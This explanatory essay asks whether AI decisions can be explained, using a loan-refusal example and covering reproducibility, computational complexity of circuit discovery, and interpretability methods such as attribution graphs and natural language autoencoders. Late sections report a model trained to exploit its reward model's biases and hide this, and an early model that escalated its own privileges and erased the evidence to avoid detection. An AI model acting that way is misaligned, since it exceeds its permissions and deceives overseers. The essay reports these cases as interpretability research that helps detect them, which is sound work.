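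A rerun can also give a different result because outside conditions have changed. Cooper and colleagues found that one of their models came with a template that inserted the current date into every prompt. When their tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6 per cent of the replies differed for this reason alone, a difference that could easily have been blamed on the chips.

The problem is greater for agents, which are AI systems that take a series of steps and use tools such as web search. Suppose the lender's agent looked up Steve's employer and found a page about redundancies, and the employer has since taken the page down. An auditor who runs the agent again will get a different page and perhaps a different decision. But the model processed the page only as tokens, so a complete token record contains everything it received from the page. The auditor can give the model that record instead of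 searching the web again.

She can't do this if she wants to know what the agent would have done after a different search, because the record doesn't contain pages the agent never opened. Mahale lists what a company would have to keep to answer such questions. It would need to record what outside information each tool read and when, the versions of the model and software, and the type of chip. It would also need to label any tool that is unsafe to run twice, since an agent that made a payment the first time would make it again. Finally, it would need to record the key that generated each random choice, which adds no overhead if engineers plan for it but is "impossible to add afterwards".

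Mahale uses an invented chain of steps to show why the keys matter, and we can adapt it to Steve's loan. An agent formats the date, picks one of two credit reports at random, and writes a summary that agrees with the report nine times in ten. One report shows a default and counts as 1, and the other is clean and counts as 0. The summary is scored the same way, and the risk score is the average of the report's value and the summary's value. For Steve, the agent picked the report with the default and summarised it correctly, so his score was 1.

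The auditor now reruns the agent from the first step with new random choices. The agent picks a report again, so the score averages 0.5, and formatting the date seems to have added half a point. Rerunning from the choice of report gives the same average, so she can't tell which step mattered. If she can reuse the original random choices in the later steps, redoing the date changes nothing, while redoing the choice of report still lowers the average by half a point. But in the one run in ten where the summary contradicts the report, even this test makes the choice of report seem to have no effect, because the score is 0.5 whichever report the agent picks.

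*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that providers may also put a new version of a model behind the same name without telling anyone. If the provider still has the old weights, physics doesn't stop an auditor from examining them, but she needs access. If she is given weights, she can check whether they are the right ones. With the original seed, the method of Karvonen and colleagues could tell a model from a copy compressed to four bits per weight almost perfectly after 300 tokens. If every copy of the old weights is gone, she would have to repeat the training. This is conceivable, since LMSYS reports that two runs of one stage of training gave identical curves, but it would require all the original data, code and settings, and enough money to train the model again.

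### How much computation physics allows

Physics also limits how much anyone can compute. Quantum mechanics limits how fast a system with a given amount of energy can change from one distinct state to another. In 2002, the physicist Seth Lloyd applied this limit to all the energy in the observable universe and estimated that the universe can have performed at most about 10^120 operations in its whole history.

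Some searches that sound modest exceed this. Yavuz could test every subset of 12 neurons, but each extra neuron doubles the number. A group of 400 neurons has

2^400 ≈ 2.6 × 10^120

subsets. If the whole universe had done nothing since the Big Bang except test them, at one operation each, it would be about 40 per cent of the way through. Large language models have far more than 400 neurons, so nobody will ever find a circuit in one by trying every subset.

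It might still be possible to find the circuit without trying every combination. A list of 100 names can be ordered in about 10^158 ways, far more than 2^400, yet a phone can alphabetize it at once by comparing names with each other, without going through most of the orderings. Similarly, suppose the lender that adds up points used 400 warning flags, and an applicant had all of them. To find the smallest set that guarantees a refusal, an auditor could start with the heaviest flag and keep adding the next heaviest until the total reached the limit, which takes at most 400 additions. Neural networks don't usually allow such a simple method. Whether they allow some other method faster than exhaustive search is a question for mathematics and computer science that can't be settled with Lloyd's figure.

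### Investigating a failure

These distinctions matter most when something has gone wrong. In *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, Schliesser (2026) argues that language models make it harder to learn from disasters. After a plane crash, investigators work backwards from the wreckage and the flight recorder. When a process that includes a language model fails, investigators can find out how the model's output contributed, but they may not be sure which prompts or internal states led to that output. Schliesser thinks this makes working backwards "very difficult if not impossible sometimes".

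The post deliberately sets aside whether the opacity comes from physical limits or from a judgement that looking inside isn't worth the resources. That is reasonable in an argument about institutions, because a hospital that can't learn from its mistakes has a problem whatever the cause. But it means the post isn't evidence of a physical barrier. In an earlier post on Crooked Timber (2026), Schliesser described this kind of ignorance as pragmatic, a trade-off between the benefit of the output and the resources needed to watch the process, but allowed that it might have a deeper cause.

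Schliesser points out that language models have no equivalent of the flight recorder, and wonders whether one is possible at a reasonable cost. Saving every activation would be expensive, but a record of the tokens, including whatever the tools returned, takes only kilobytes and shows which prompts the model received. An investigator can also rerun the model a thousand times, changing one sentence of the prompt each time, whereas a crash investigator can't fly the plane again. She may still struggle to say what the activations mean, and a better recorder wouldn't help with that.

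One reader, D. S. Battistoli, goes further in the comments. Battistoli writes that a ruler can send an auditor to find out why a bureaucracy did something, but that, as far as we know, no auditor could ever map how a language model produced its outputs. Battistoli's example is an Amazon hiring system that marked down CVs with terms referring to women. But by Battistoli's own account, the company had a good idea of what in the data was causing this and couldn't get rid of it. The fault therefore seems to have been easier to explain than to repair. Schliesser replied that future developments might make the steps inside language models easier to audit.

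Sometimes the records really are gone. Schliesser quotes the philosopher George Smith, also a specialist in turbine failures, and the historian Jed Buchwald as saying that if investigators can't rule out a factor as the cause of an aircraft crash, that alone can be reason enough to guard against it in future. A lender that has lost Steve's application can't tell him why it refused him, but it can invite him to apply again and keep the file.

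## Checking whether the computation is too hard

An explanation may be too hard to compute even when everything about the decision is on record. People who say this may mean that no algorithm answers the question in every case, or that algorithms exist but become too slow to use as the cases grow. The first claim is almost never true of a neural network. Strong theorems support the second, but they cover large classes of networks, and applying them to the one that refused Steve takes further evidence.

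### Questions no algorithm can settle

Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. Rice's theorem, proved by the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice in the early 1950s, extends this result to any property of a program's behaviour, as opposed to its code, that some programs have and others don't. For example, no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it refuses at least one applicant.

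To see why, suppose a checker could determine whether any given program ever refuses anyone. To find out whether some other program stops, we could write a loan program that first runs that program, ignores its result, and then refuses whoever applied. The loan program refuses people if the other program stops, and never refuses anyone if it runs forever. We could therefore use the checker to find out whether any program stops, which contradicts Turing's theorem. A similar argument works for every property that Rice's theorem covers.

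The trick requires a loan program that can contain any other program, including one that never stops. A fixed neural network can't do that, because it does the same number of multiplications for every applicant and then stops. If the form has 20 yes-or-no entries, an auditor can find out whether the network ever refuses anyone by running it on all 1,048,576 possible forms, which a laptop could do in under an hour. With 100 entries, this would take about 40 trillion years at a billion forms a second. The question is still decidable, but the auditor has good reason to look for a better method.

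This is still true if incomes and debts can have any number of decimal places. There are then infinitely many possible forms, but the units can be on or off in only finitely many patterns, and ordinary algebra can handle the weighted sum that each pattern gives. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) notes that verification programs can settle questions about such networks exactly.

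A large language model is finite too. If it has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and reads at most 100,000 tokens at a time, it can receive about 10^500,000 different texts, and it does a limited amount of arithmetic to choose each token. *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019) proves that some designs used for language can carry out any computation, but the proof relies on exact fractions such as 1/(j + 1), which need more digits as j grows. Real models round their numbers, and a 16-bit number has at most 65,536 possible values.

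Undecidability returns for an agent that can write notes, read them back and carry on without limit. With unlimited memory, it could follow the steps of any program it was given, so no algorithm could tell, for every set of instructions, whether it would ever approve a loan. If its memory is limited but its time isn't, the question is decidable but can be extremely slow to answer, because n bits of memory can hold 2^n states before one has to repeat. PSPACE is the class of problems that need only a reasonable amount of memory but perhaps an enormous amount of time. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) places a problem of this kind at that level: finding the smallest working part of a network whose neurons keep stimulating one another over time.

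Most of this difficulty doesn't apply to Steve's refusal. The run that produced it has already stopped, so an auditor with the records can replay it in the same number of steps. But an alternative run in which Steve owes less might never stop. If the auditor asks only what the agent would have done within 10,000 steps, she can find out by running that alternative for 10,000 steps.

### Which entries are enough?

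Time is the more serious obstacle. A problem is in the class P if some algorithm solves every case in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the case's size, such as its square or cube. Computer scientists call this polynomial time and treat it as a rough test of whether a problem is feasible to solve.

Suppose the lender uses a neural network and a form with 20 yes-or-no entries, and Steve asks whether he could have got the loan by changing at most three of them. If someone suggests three entries, the auditor can check whether changing them works by running the network once. The class NP consists of problems like this, in which a computer can confirm a "yes" in polynomial time once it has the right hint, though finding the hint may be much harder.

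Now suppose Steve asks whether his answers to three particular entries were enough to guarantee the refusal. One approved form with the same three answers would prove that they weren't, but the auditor might have to try all 131,072 ways of filling in the other 17 entries to prove that they were. Problems like this, in which a "no" answer is easy to confirm, belong to a class called coNP, the counterpart of NP.

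Asking whether some set of three entries was enough combines the two difficulties. The auditor has to find a set that guarantees the refusal however the other entries are filled in, so even someone who guesses the right set still has to solve a coNP problem to confirm it. Such problems belong to the next level up, Σ₂ (read "sigma two"), which contains the problems that would be in NP if a computer could answer any NP question in a single step. There are 1,140 sets of three entries on this form, and checking every set against every way of filling in the rest would take about 149 million runs. With 60 entries, the same search would take about 156,000 years at a billion runs a second.

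*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) tests the common belief that simple models are easier to interpret than neural networks by working out how hard such questions are for different kinds of model. In the table, a problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

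| Question about one decision | Decision tree | Single weighted sum | Multi-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that reverses it? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Is this set of entries sufficient? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient set? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the other entries lead to approval? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

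(#P is the counting version of NP, and most computer scientists believe it is harder than Σ₂.)

The weighted sum is easy because the entries don't interact, so the auditor can take the most influential ones first, as she could with the 400 warning flags.

A multi-layer network can combine the entries using any logical formula. If x and y are each 0 or 1, a unit that computes max(0, 1 − x) outputs "not x", and one that computes max(0, x + y − 1) outputs "x and y". Every other formula can be built from enough of these units, so a network can encode any puzzle that a formula can express.

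For example, suppose a town wants a guard at one or both ends of every street, using as few guards as possible. This problem is NP-hard. We can build a network with one input for each street corner, which is 1 if a guard stands there and 0 if not. For each street between corners a and b, a unit computes max(0, 1 − a − b), which is 1 only if the street has no guard. The network approves the plan if all these units output 0. Starting from a plan with no guards, the smallest change that gets approval is the smallest set of guards that covers every street. A fast method for finding the smallest such change for any network would therefore solve the guard problem quickly for any town.

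However, hardness proofs like this one use networks designed to contain a difficult puzzle, not networks trained on past loans. A lender's network may not contain such a puzzle. Barceló and colleagues list their focus on the worst case as a limitation.

Their results also show that a model can be easy to explain even when some computation about it is hard. People often recommend decision trees because anyone can follow them, yet finding the smallest sufficient set for a tree is NP-complete. If a tree refuses Steve because his income is low and his debts are high, those two facts are a sufficient reason whether or not a smaller one exists. The auditor can also go through the entries one at a time, dropping each one unless the rest are not enough without it. For a tree, this takes polynomial time and leaves a reason with no unnecessary entries, though perhaps not the smallest one.

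### Changing the question or using the structure

Small changes to what counts as an explanation can make the computation much easier. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) studies sets of entries that fix a decision with a chosen probability instead of with certainty. It compares explaining one applicant's decision with finding a set of entries that works well on average over a fixed collection of past applicants. The paper calls the second kind of explanation global, although it covers only those applicants.

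Suppose a model refused 60 of 100 past applicants. If we pick two of them at random, allowing the same person twice, the chance that they got the same decision is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Now suppose that 50 of the applicants had high debts and the model refused all of those, along with 10 of the other 50. If we pick both people from the same debt group, the chance of a match is 1 in the high-debt group and 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68 in the other, for an average of 0.84. Grouping applicants by an additional entry never lowers this average. An auditor can therefore start with every entry and remove them one at a time for as long as the average stays high enough. When she can't remove any more, no smaller subset of the remaining entries would keep the average high enough. This takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, including a neural network.

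The method can fail when the auditor is explaining only Steve's decision, because an extra fact about one person can make the decision less predictable. High debts might make refusal 90 per cent likely, but adding a paid-off house might lower that to 50 per cent. So the auditor might stop at a set of facts that contains a smaller set just as good. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding a set with no superfluous facts for one applicant is NP-hard for neural networks, even with a fixed collection of past cases. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee finding a set within a fixed multiple of the smallest possible size.

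A model's structure can also help. An auditor may want to show that a lender's model never uses some entry, such as marital status. Two forms that differ only in that entry but get different decisions would prove that the model uses it. Simas (2026) proves in *Less Is Harder Than More* that confirming no such pair exists is coNP-complete in general, even with only two possible decisions. But Simas also audited a program for recognising handwritten digits, which reads an image as 16 blocks with four possible values each. On 510 test images, 11 blocks were enough to recover every prediction. Over all 4^16 (about 4.3 billion) possible inputs, 15 blocks were needed to do so.

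Simas could settle this without trying every input because the program was a decision tree. Each of its endpoints covers a range of values for each block and gives one prediction. If two endpoints give different predictions but their ranges overlap on all the blocks we keep, the blocks we dropped mattered. Comparing every pair of endpoints finds all such conflicts. Testing on 510 images had made four blocks look useless when they weren't, so the answer can depend heavily on which inputs an explanation has to cover.

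### Finding a small circuit

The same questions arise about the parts inside a network. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) defines a sufficient circuit as a set of neurons that still gives the network's output when we delete all the others. The whole network is always a sufficient circuit, so the interesting task is finding a small one.

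For a single input, deciding whether a sufficient circuit of at most a given size exists is NP-complete. One run is enough to check a proposed circuit, but there are about 10^109 ways to choose 50 units from the larger loan network's 3,000. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem becomes Σ₂-complete, because even checking a proposed circuit may require searching through all the inputs.

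Hard problems sometimes become manageable when one feature of them is small. The guard problem can be solved in roughly 2^k steps for each street, where k is the number of guards allowed, so a town with a million streets and ten guards needs only about a billion steps. Adolfi and colleagues looked for similar escapes for circuits and mostly found none. Keeping the network shallow doesn't remove the difficulty, and neither does limiting the number of inputs, the size of the weights or the size of the circuit. (These results depend on a further conjecture, similar to the one that P and NP differ.)

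Accepting an approximate answer also helps less than one might hope. Adolfi and colleagues rule out polynomial-time methods that always find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, and methods that can get as close to the smallest size as we like given more time. They also rule out three kinds of method that allow a small chance of failure. These results again concern all networks. Ruling out methods that get arbitrarily close also doesn't by itself rule out a method that always finds a circuit at most, for example, twice the smallest size.

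Other questions about a network's insides are easy to answer. An auditor can find in polynomial time neurons that respond to one list of applicants and not to another, by running the network on both lists. She can also remove every combination of neurons in a small group and check whether the decision changes. The work doubles with each neuron added to the group but grows slowly with the size of the network, which is why Yavuz could test every subset of a group of 12 neurons in a language model.

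Adolfi and colleagues think the gap between one input and all inputs partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit matches a network on the researchers' tests but fails elsewhere. They may be right, but a simpler explanation is that a circuit tested on only a hundred inputs can fail on the next one, however easy or hard it was to find.

### A breaking point in twelve checks

Adolfi and colleagues also found a weaker version of the circuit problem that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. The task is to find a circuit that gives the right output for one input, and to identify one neuron in it whose removal would change that output. They call such a circuit quasi-minimal.

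The algorithm is a binary search. Suppose a network with eight hidden units refuses Steve, and would approve him if we deleted all eight. The auditor numbers the units in any order and proceeds as follows:

1. She deletes units 1 to 4. The network still refuses Steve, so she can do without those four.
2. She deletes units 1 to 6. The network now approves him, so she has gone too far.
3. She deletes units 1 to 5. The network refuses him again.

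Units 6, 7 and 8 are therefore enough for the refusal, and removing unit 6 from that circuit reverses it. Deleting no units leaves the refusal in place and deleting all of them reverses it, so when units are deleted one at a time, there must always be a deletion that reverses the refusal. Each check halves the range left to search, so the larger loan network's 3,000 units would need at most 12 checks, or about 25 million multiplications.

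This faster search gives the auditor a weaker result. She doesn't know whether units 7 and 8 do anything, and with an unlucky numbering the circuit could be almost the whole network. The result holds only for Steve's application. Unit 6 is a breaking point of the small circuit but not necessarily of the intact network, where one of the deleted units may be able to serve the same function. She can repeat the search with other numberings, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest using the network's weights to choose numberings that are likely to give smaller circuits.

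Hadad and colleagues use a toy network to show how much the word "minimal" can obscure. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Its six parts compute x₂, x₁ (twice), "exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is 1" (twice), and 0. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of its parts are 1. The duplicates cancel out, so the output always equals x₂.

| What the circuit guarantees | Example | Parts |
|---|---|---|
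| Removing at least one of its parts breaks it | All except the part that is always 0 | 5 |
| Removing any single part breaks it | The x₂ part and both x₁ parts | 3 |
| Removing any group of parts breaks it | One x₁ part and one "exactly one" part | 2 |
| No working circuit is smaller | The x₂ part | 1 |

The binary search provides only the guarantee in the top row. A researcher who wanted to know how the network works would learn much more from the bottom row, which shows that the network copies x₂. The two-part circuit also gives the right output every time, but it does so indirectly.

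Adolfi and colleagues argue that popular tools for finding circuits do something similar. One tool tests components one at a time and removes each one if doing so has little effect on the output. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to find the smallest circuit in every network. But it can find circuits with at least one breaking point, which may be why its results often look reasonable.

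### Trained networks and worst cases

The hardness theorems are about all possible networks, so they don't rule out a fast method that works on every network anyone has trained. An earlier paper by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, calls basic circuit-finding questions "infeasibly demanding to answer even approximately". This is correct for the worst case but easy to mistake for a claim about ordinary cases.

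The 2025 paper acknowledges that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but says that the evidence to date "speaks against this". It cites experiments in which circuit-finding tools disagreed with one another or returned circuits that didn't match the network. Those failures are a reason for caution, but the experiments don't show whether the problem is hard or the tools people had tried were poor.

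Experience with another NP-complete problem is more encouraging. The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to decide whether any choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. It was the first problem proved NP-complete, yet engineers routinely use programs called SAT solvers to check chip designs, sometimes with millions of variables. The same solvers can get stuck on much smaller formulas, such as one for fitting 21 pigeons into 20 holes with at most one pigeon in each, so the structure of a case can matter more than its size. Because finding a small circuit for one input is NP-complete, an auditor can efficiently translate it into a SAT problem and give it to a solver, which Adolfi and colleagues recommend trying. The version that covers all inputs is in Σ₂, and most computer scientists believe that no such efficient translation exists for it.

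Hadad and colleagues tested a related approach on trained networks. They wanted circuits whose output provably stays close to the full network's for all of the infinitely many inputs in a region around each chosen input. They gave the network and a candidate circuit the same input and used a verification program to check whether the two outputs could differ by more than a set amount anywhere in the region. They removed components one at a time, keeping each removal only if the program could prove that the outputs stayed within that amount. For comparison, they also ran the procedure checking only the chosen inputs.

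| Network's task | Components | Time when checking only chosen inputs | Share of those circuits that held throughout the region | Time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a taxiing aircraft | 8 filters | 0.01 seconds | 9.5% | 3 minutes |
| Reading handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 0.3 seconds | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Recognising traffic signs | 48 filters | 0.1 seconds | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
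| Classifying small photographs | 72 filters | 0.2 seconds | 46.5% | 50 minutes |

A filter is a group of weights that a network applies across a whole image. All the circuits found with proofs held throughout the region, and they were only slightly larger than the others. Verifying a network this way is itself NP-hard, but the verification program usually succeeded. Hadad and colleagues used it to test the quickly found circuits with a limit of 45 seconds per query, and between 1 and 5 per cent of the tests timed out.

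They could sometimes prove that a circuit was the smallest possible. Their method looks for groups of components where the circuit must contain at least one member of each group. The smallest set that includes a member of every group is the smallest circuit. Steve's five flags work the same way. Every set of flags whose removal would get Steve the loan includes high debts or low income, so those two together are enough for a refusal. Finding the smallest set with a member of every group is also NP-hard, but solvers often handle it well. On the digit network, the method gave a lower limit on the circuit's size, and in some runs the circuit they had already found was exactly that size.

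These are small networks. The digit network has 10,479 weights and constants, about 1/200 as many as the larger loan network, and Hadad and colleagues say that verifying transformers, the design behind most language models, still poses major challenges. NP-hardness didn't prevent exact answers about these four trained networks, but the experiments don't show how the time would grow for a network with billions of weights. The time rose from 3 minutes to 50 between the smallest and largest examples, which gives no reason to expect it to stay manageable.

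### Deciding what caused the outcome

Deciding whether something was an actual cause can be hard for similar reasons. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition meant to handle cases with backup causes, where the "but for" test fails. In Halpern's 2015 version, we may keep some other facts as they actually were while we imagine that the candidate cause didn't happen. In the case of Suzy and the backup rock, we can keep the fact that the second rock never touched the bottle. The bottle then stays whole without Suzy's throw, so her throw was a cause.

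In a neural network, the other facts include the values of the internal units. An auditor who wants to know whether Steve's debts caused his refusal can lower the debts on his form while holding some units at the values they had when the network refused him. If the network then approves him, the debts were a cause. She can test any one choice of units to hold with a single run, but there are 2^3000 possible choices in the larger loan network. Deciding whether a single fact was a cause is NP-complete under this definition.

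The difficulty depends on how we define a cause, even when the system stays the same. For Halpern and Pearl's original definition, Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz proved that the problem is Σ₂-complete in general, and NP-complete if every variable has only two possible values. The 2015 version is one level easier because it lets us hold facts only at their actual values.

Many cases are easy under any of these definitions. If lowering Steve's debts reverses the refusal with nothing else held fixed, one run shows that his debts were a cause. The search becomes long only when that test fails and the auditor must check whether some combination of units was masking the effect. If she knows where the network's backup pathway is, she can test the right combination directly.

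### What the hardness results assume

The proofs that these problems are NP-hard don't depend on any conjecture. They show that a fast algorithm for, say, finding the smallest sufficient circuit would give us a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. To conclude that no fast algorithm exists, we also have to assume that P and NP differ. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) reported in late November that this question is still open. If P equaled NP, the problems in Σ₂ would also be solvable in polynomial time, because the single-step answers that define the class would take only polynomial time.

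Even a proof that P equals NP might not help the auditor with Steve's case. An algorithm counts as polynomial even if its work grows as the twentieth power of the number of entries, which for a form with 100 entries would be 10^40 steps. And a proof that P and NP differ wouldn't mean his case is hard, because a problem can have some extremely hard cases and many easy ones.

The belief that a particular problem is hard is less secure than the belief that P and NP differ. Much of the cryptography that protects the internet relies on problems that experts have failed to solve quickly, such as factoring large numbers, and nobody has proved that factoring is NP-hard. Sometimes such a problem turns out to be easy. SIKE, a method for exchanging secret keys based on a 2011 scheme, was meant to withstand even quantum computers. In 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it using a single ordinary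 processor core, which took about an hour for the smallest version. Their attack doesn't imply that P equals NP, but it does show that a decade of failed attempts doesn't prove a task infeasible.

There is stronger evidence that finding the smallest circuit is hard in general than there was that SIKE was secure, because a fast method that worked on every network would prove that P equals NP. But no theorem of this kind covers the networks that people actually train. People believe the circuits in those networks are hard to find because attempts have failed, which is also why they believed SIKE was secure.

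## Checking whether explanation costs too much today

A lender that has the weights, the application and a fast computer may still tell Steve that explaining why it refused him would cost too much. This can be true even if no theorem or law of nature rules out an explanation. But prices change, so the claim can go out of date, and nobody can check it unless the lender states what amount it considers too much.

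### Naming a price

Besides the agent, access, target and standard, a testable claim about cost needs a price and a date. Suppose the lender uses a language model with eight billion weights and says:

*In December 2026, our two analysts, with the model's weights and $500 for each decision, cannot tell whether changing one fact on a form would reverse a refusal.*

This is false, because the analysts can change the fact and run the model again for a fraction of a cent. The lender probably means that they can't describe the steps inside the model that led to the refusal. That task is harder and needs its own standard. For example, the description might have to predict what happens in nine out of ten cases when someone alters one of those steps. An outsider could then give the analysts $50,000 and 100 refusals, alter the steps, and count the correct predictions.

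Whether an explanation costs too much also depends on what is at stake. Spending $500 to explain why someone was refused a $300 credit limit makes little sense, but $500 is a small sum compared with a mortgage or the cost of investigating a death in a hospital.

The price of one explanation can also be misleading, because much of the cost may come from building the tools. If a tool costs $200,000 to build and $2 each time someone uses it, then n explanations cost

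200,000/n + 2

dollars each. That is $202 for a thousand explanations and $2.20 for a million. A lender that asks what it would cost to explain only Steve's refusal will get a frightening answer.

### Tracing a circuit by hand

Anthropic published figures for a task of this kind in March 2025. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) wanted to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, got from a prompt to its next word. Each of the model's neurons seemed to have several unrelated functions, so the researchers trained a second network, with 30 million units called features, to imitate the part of each layer that contains the neurons. Most features are off at any given moment, and many respond to something a person can name, such as Texas. The researchers drew a graph of how the features influenced one another in producing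 a particular word, removed the weak connections, and grouped related features by hand.

When the prompt is "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continues with "Austin". The graph showed a path from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas and "capital" to Austin. It also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

The graph describes the imitation, so Lindsey and colleagues had to test it on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered "Sacramento". They had labelled and grouped the features before measuring these effects, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit. Some tests of this kind can't fail, because the procedure guarantees part of the predicted effect inside the network. The researchers therefore give most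 weight to changes in the model's answers.

Such a graph can be more faithful than the model's own account. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the same model adds 36 and 59. One path approximates the answer while another works out the last digit. But if someone asks the model how it got 95, it describes carrying the 1, the method taught at school, which would justify the answer but isn't how the model reached it.

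Lindsey and colleagues got "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic put the work at a few hours per circuit, even for prompts only tens of words long. If each attempt takes an analyst three hours at $100 an hour, whether or not it succeeds, each useful explanation costs $1,200, plus the cost of training the second network. Each graph explains only one token of output. That may be enough if the lender's model only writes "refuse". If it first writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, tracing all of them would take 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work, though an investigator would probably trace only the few that seemed to matter.

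The researchers judged for themselves what counted as satisfying, and they say the rate is hard to quantify. Even their successes captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. The graphs copy attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, from the original model without explaining them. They also contain error terms, which nobody can interpret, to make up the difference between the two networks. In about half of the poems they studied, Lindsey and colleagues found features for a rhyme the model would use to end the next line. In the other half, the model may not have planned a rhyme, or the tool may have missed the plan.

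They also studied a case where they knew part of the answer in advance. Other researchers had trained a model to seek high scores from the scoring system used in its training, including by exploiting that system's known biases, and not to reveal this. A feature for these biases was active in all 100 short texts when they were laid out as conversations with an assistant, but in only 1 of them without that layout. The model often ended a poem with a rhyme about the poem itself, which the scoring system supposedly rewarded. Suppressing the features for the biases cut the chance of this from about 48 per cent to about 12 per cent.

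The scoring system also supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and the model recommended chocolate as the best ingredient for soup. The graph attributed this answer mostly to ordinary cooking features and only slightly to the hidden goal. Yet suppressing the features for the goal changed the answer to "vegetables". An investigator who reported only the strongest path would have left out a factor that affected the answer.

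### Translating activations into English

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a method that replaces much of the work of reading graphs. It uses two language models that both start as copies of the one under study. The first receives an activation, which is one layer's numbers for one token, and describes it in English. The second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for getting close to the original.

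The researchers score the pair by

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation).

A pair that always guesses the mean activation scores 0, and a perfect pair scores 1. Training both models first on summaries of text usually gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the pairs tested, which were for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The score rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so if one increase takes ten times as many steps, another increase of the same size takes ten times as many again.

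To test whether the descriptions relate to what the model does, they went back to the rhyming poem. The first line ends with "grab it", and Opus 4.6 normally ends the second with "rabbit". They took the description at the end of the first line, changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese, and had the second model turn both versions into activations. They then added the difference between the two to the activation in Opus 4.6. With a strong enough change, the second line usually ended in "mouse" or "house". But the steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

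The method also helped the team find the cause of a real fault. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of that language well before it wrote anything in it. This led the team to look for faulty training data, and they confirmed the cause when they found examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

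Anthropic now uses such descriptions when it tests models before release. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) recounts one case in which an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to give itself more privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. According to the descriptions, the removal was an attempt to avoid detection. People often say that nobody can recover this kind of motivating reason from an AI. Such a description is also the hardest kind to check, because there is no independent record of the model's motive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had stronger evidence from a test on the model with the hidden goal. AI agents that could read the descriptions found the root cause of the model's behaviour more often than agents with other tools, and could do so without seeing its training data.

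The method's output still takes a long time to read, because it includes a separate description for each token. If a conversation has 10,000 tokens and each description is 150 words, the output is 1.5 million words, which would take a person 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over up to 256 tokens at a time. At 256 tokens, the same conversation needs 40 descriptions, which take 24 minutes to read. Averaging helped the tool reveal that a model was making something up, as long as the stretch of tokens was no longer than the invented passage. But it hid a secret word that showed up mainly at one point in the conversation.

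### Does a good score mean a true description?

The training score measures how well the second model can recover an activation from its description. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that a false description can pass this test, because it can identify an activation without describing it accurately. For example, if the first model always wrote "a sad song about rain" when an applicant's income was low, the second could learn what that phrase stood for and recover the activation.

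Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training goal doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. They limit the problem by starting from ordinary summaries and penalising the first model for drifting too far from its earlier way of writing. The descriptions still contain false statements about the text the model was reading. They tend to get the theme right and the details wrong, such as naming a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), the rate of such errors doesn't fall with training. Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more often true, so an auditor can partly guard against errors by trusting those claims.

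The score can also overstate how well a reconstruction matches its activation, because reconstructions may also resemble activations they weren't meant to match. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) corrects for this. If a reconstruction has a similarity of 0.8 to the right activation, but reconstructions average 0.5 with the wrong ones, the corrected score is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

Bazzani and Mossing tested the method on questions with known answers. They used Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion weights, and trained the describing and reconstructing models for 500 rounds. Every result improved in the first 100 rounds, but they then diverged even though the training score kept rising.

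| What the descriptions had to reveal | How the researchers checked | After the first 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A secret word that a model had learned to conceal | They knew the word | Kept improving for most of the training |
| When someone wrote a passage from an old book | The book's date | Got worse |
| A technique for a maths problem that the model answered without showing any working | An AI judged whether the technique was plausible | Got worse |
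| Whether a misleading hint caused a wrong answer | They removed the hint and ran the model again | Stayed about the same |

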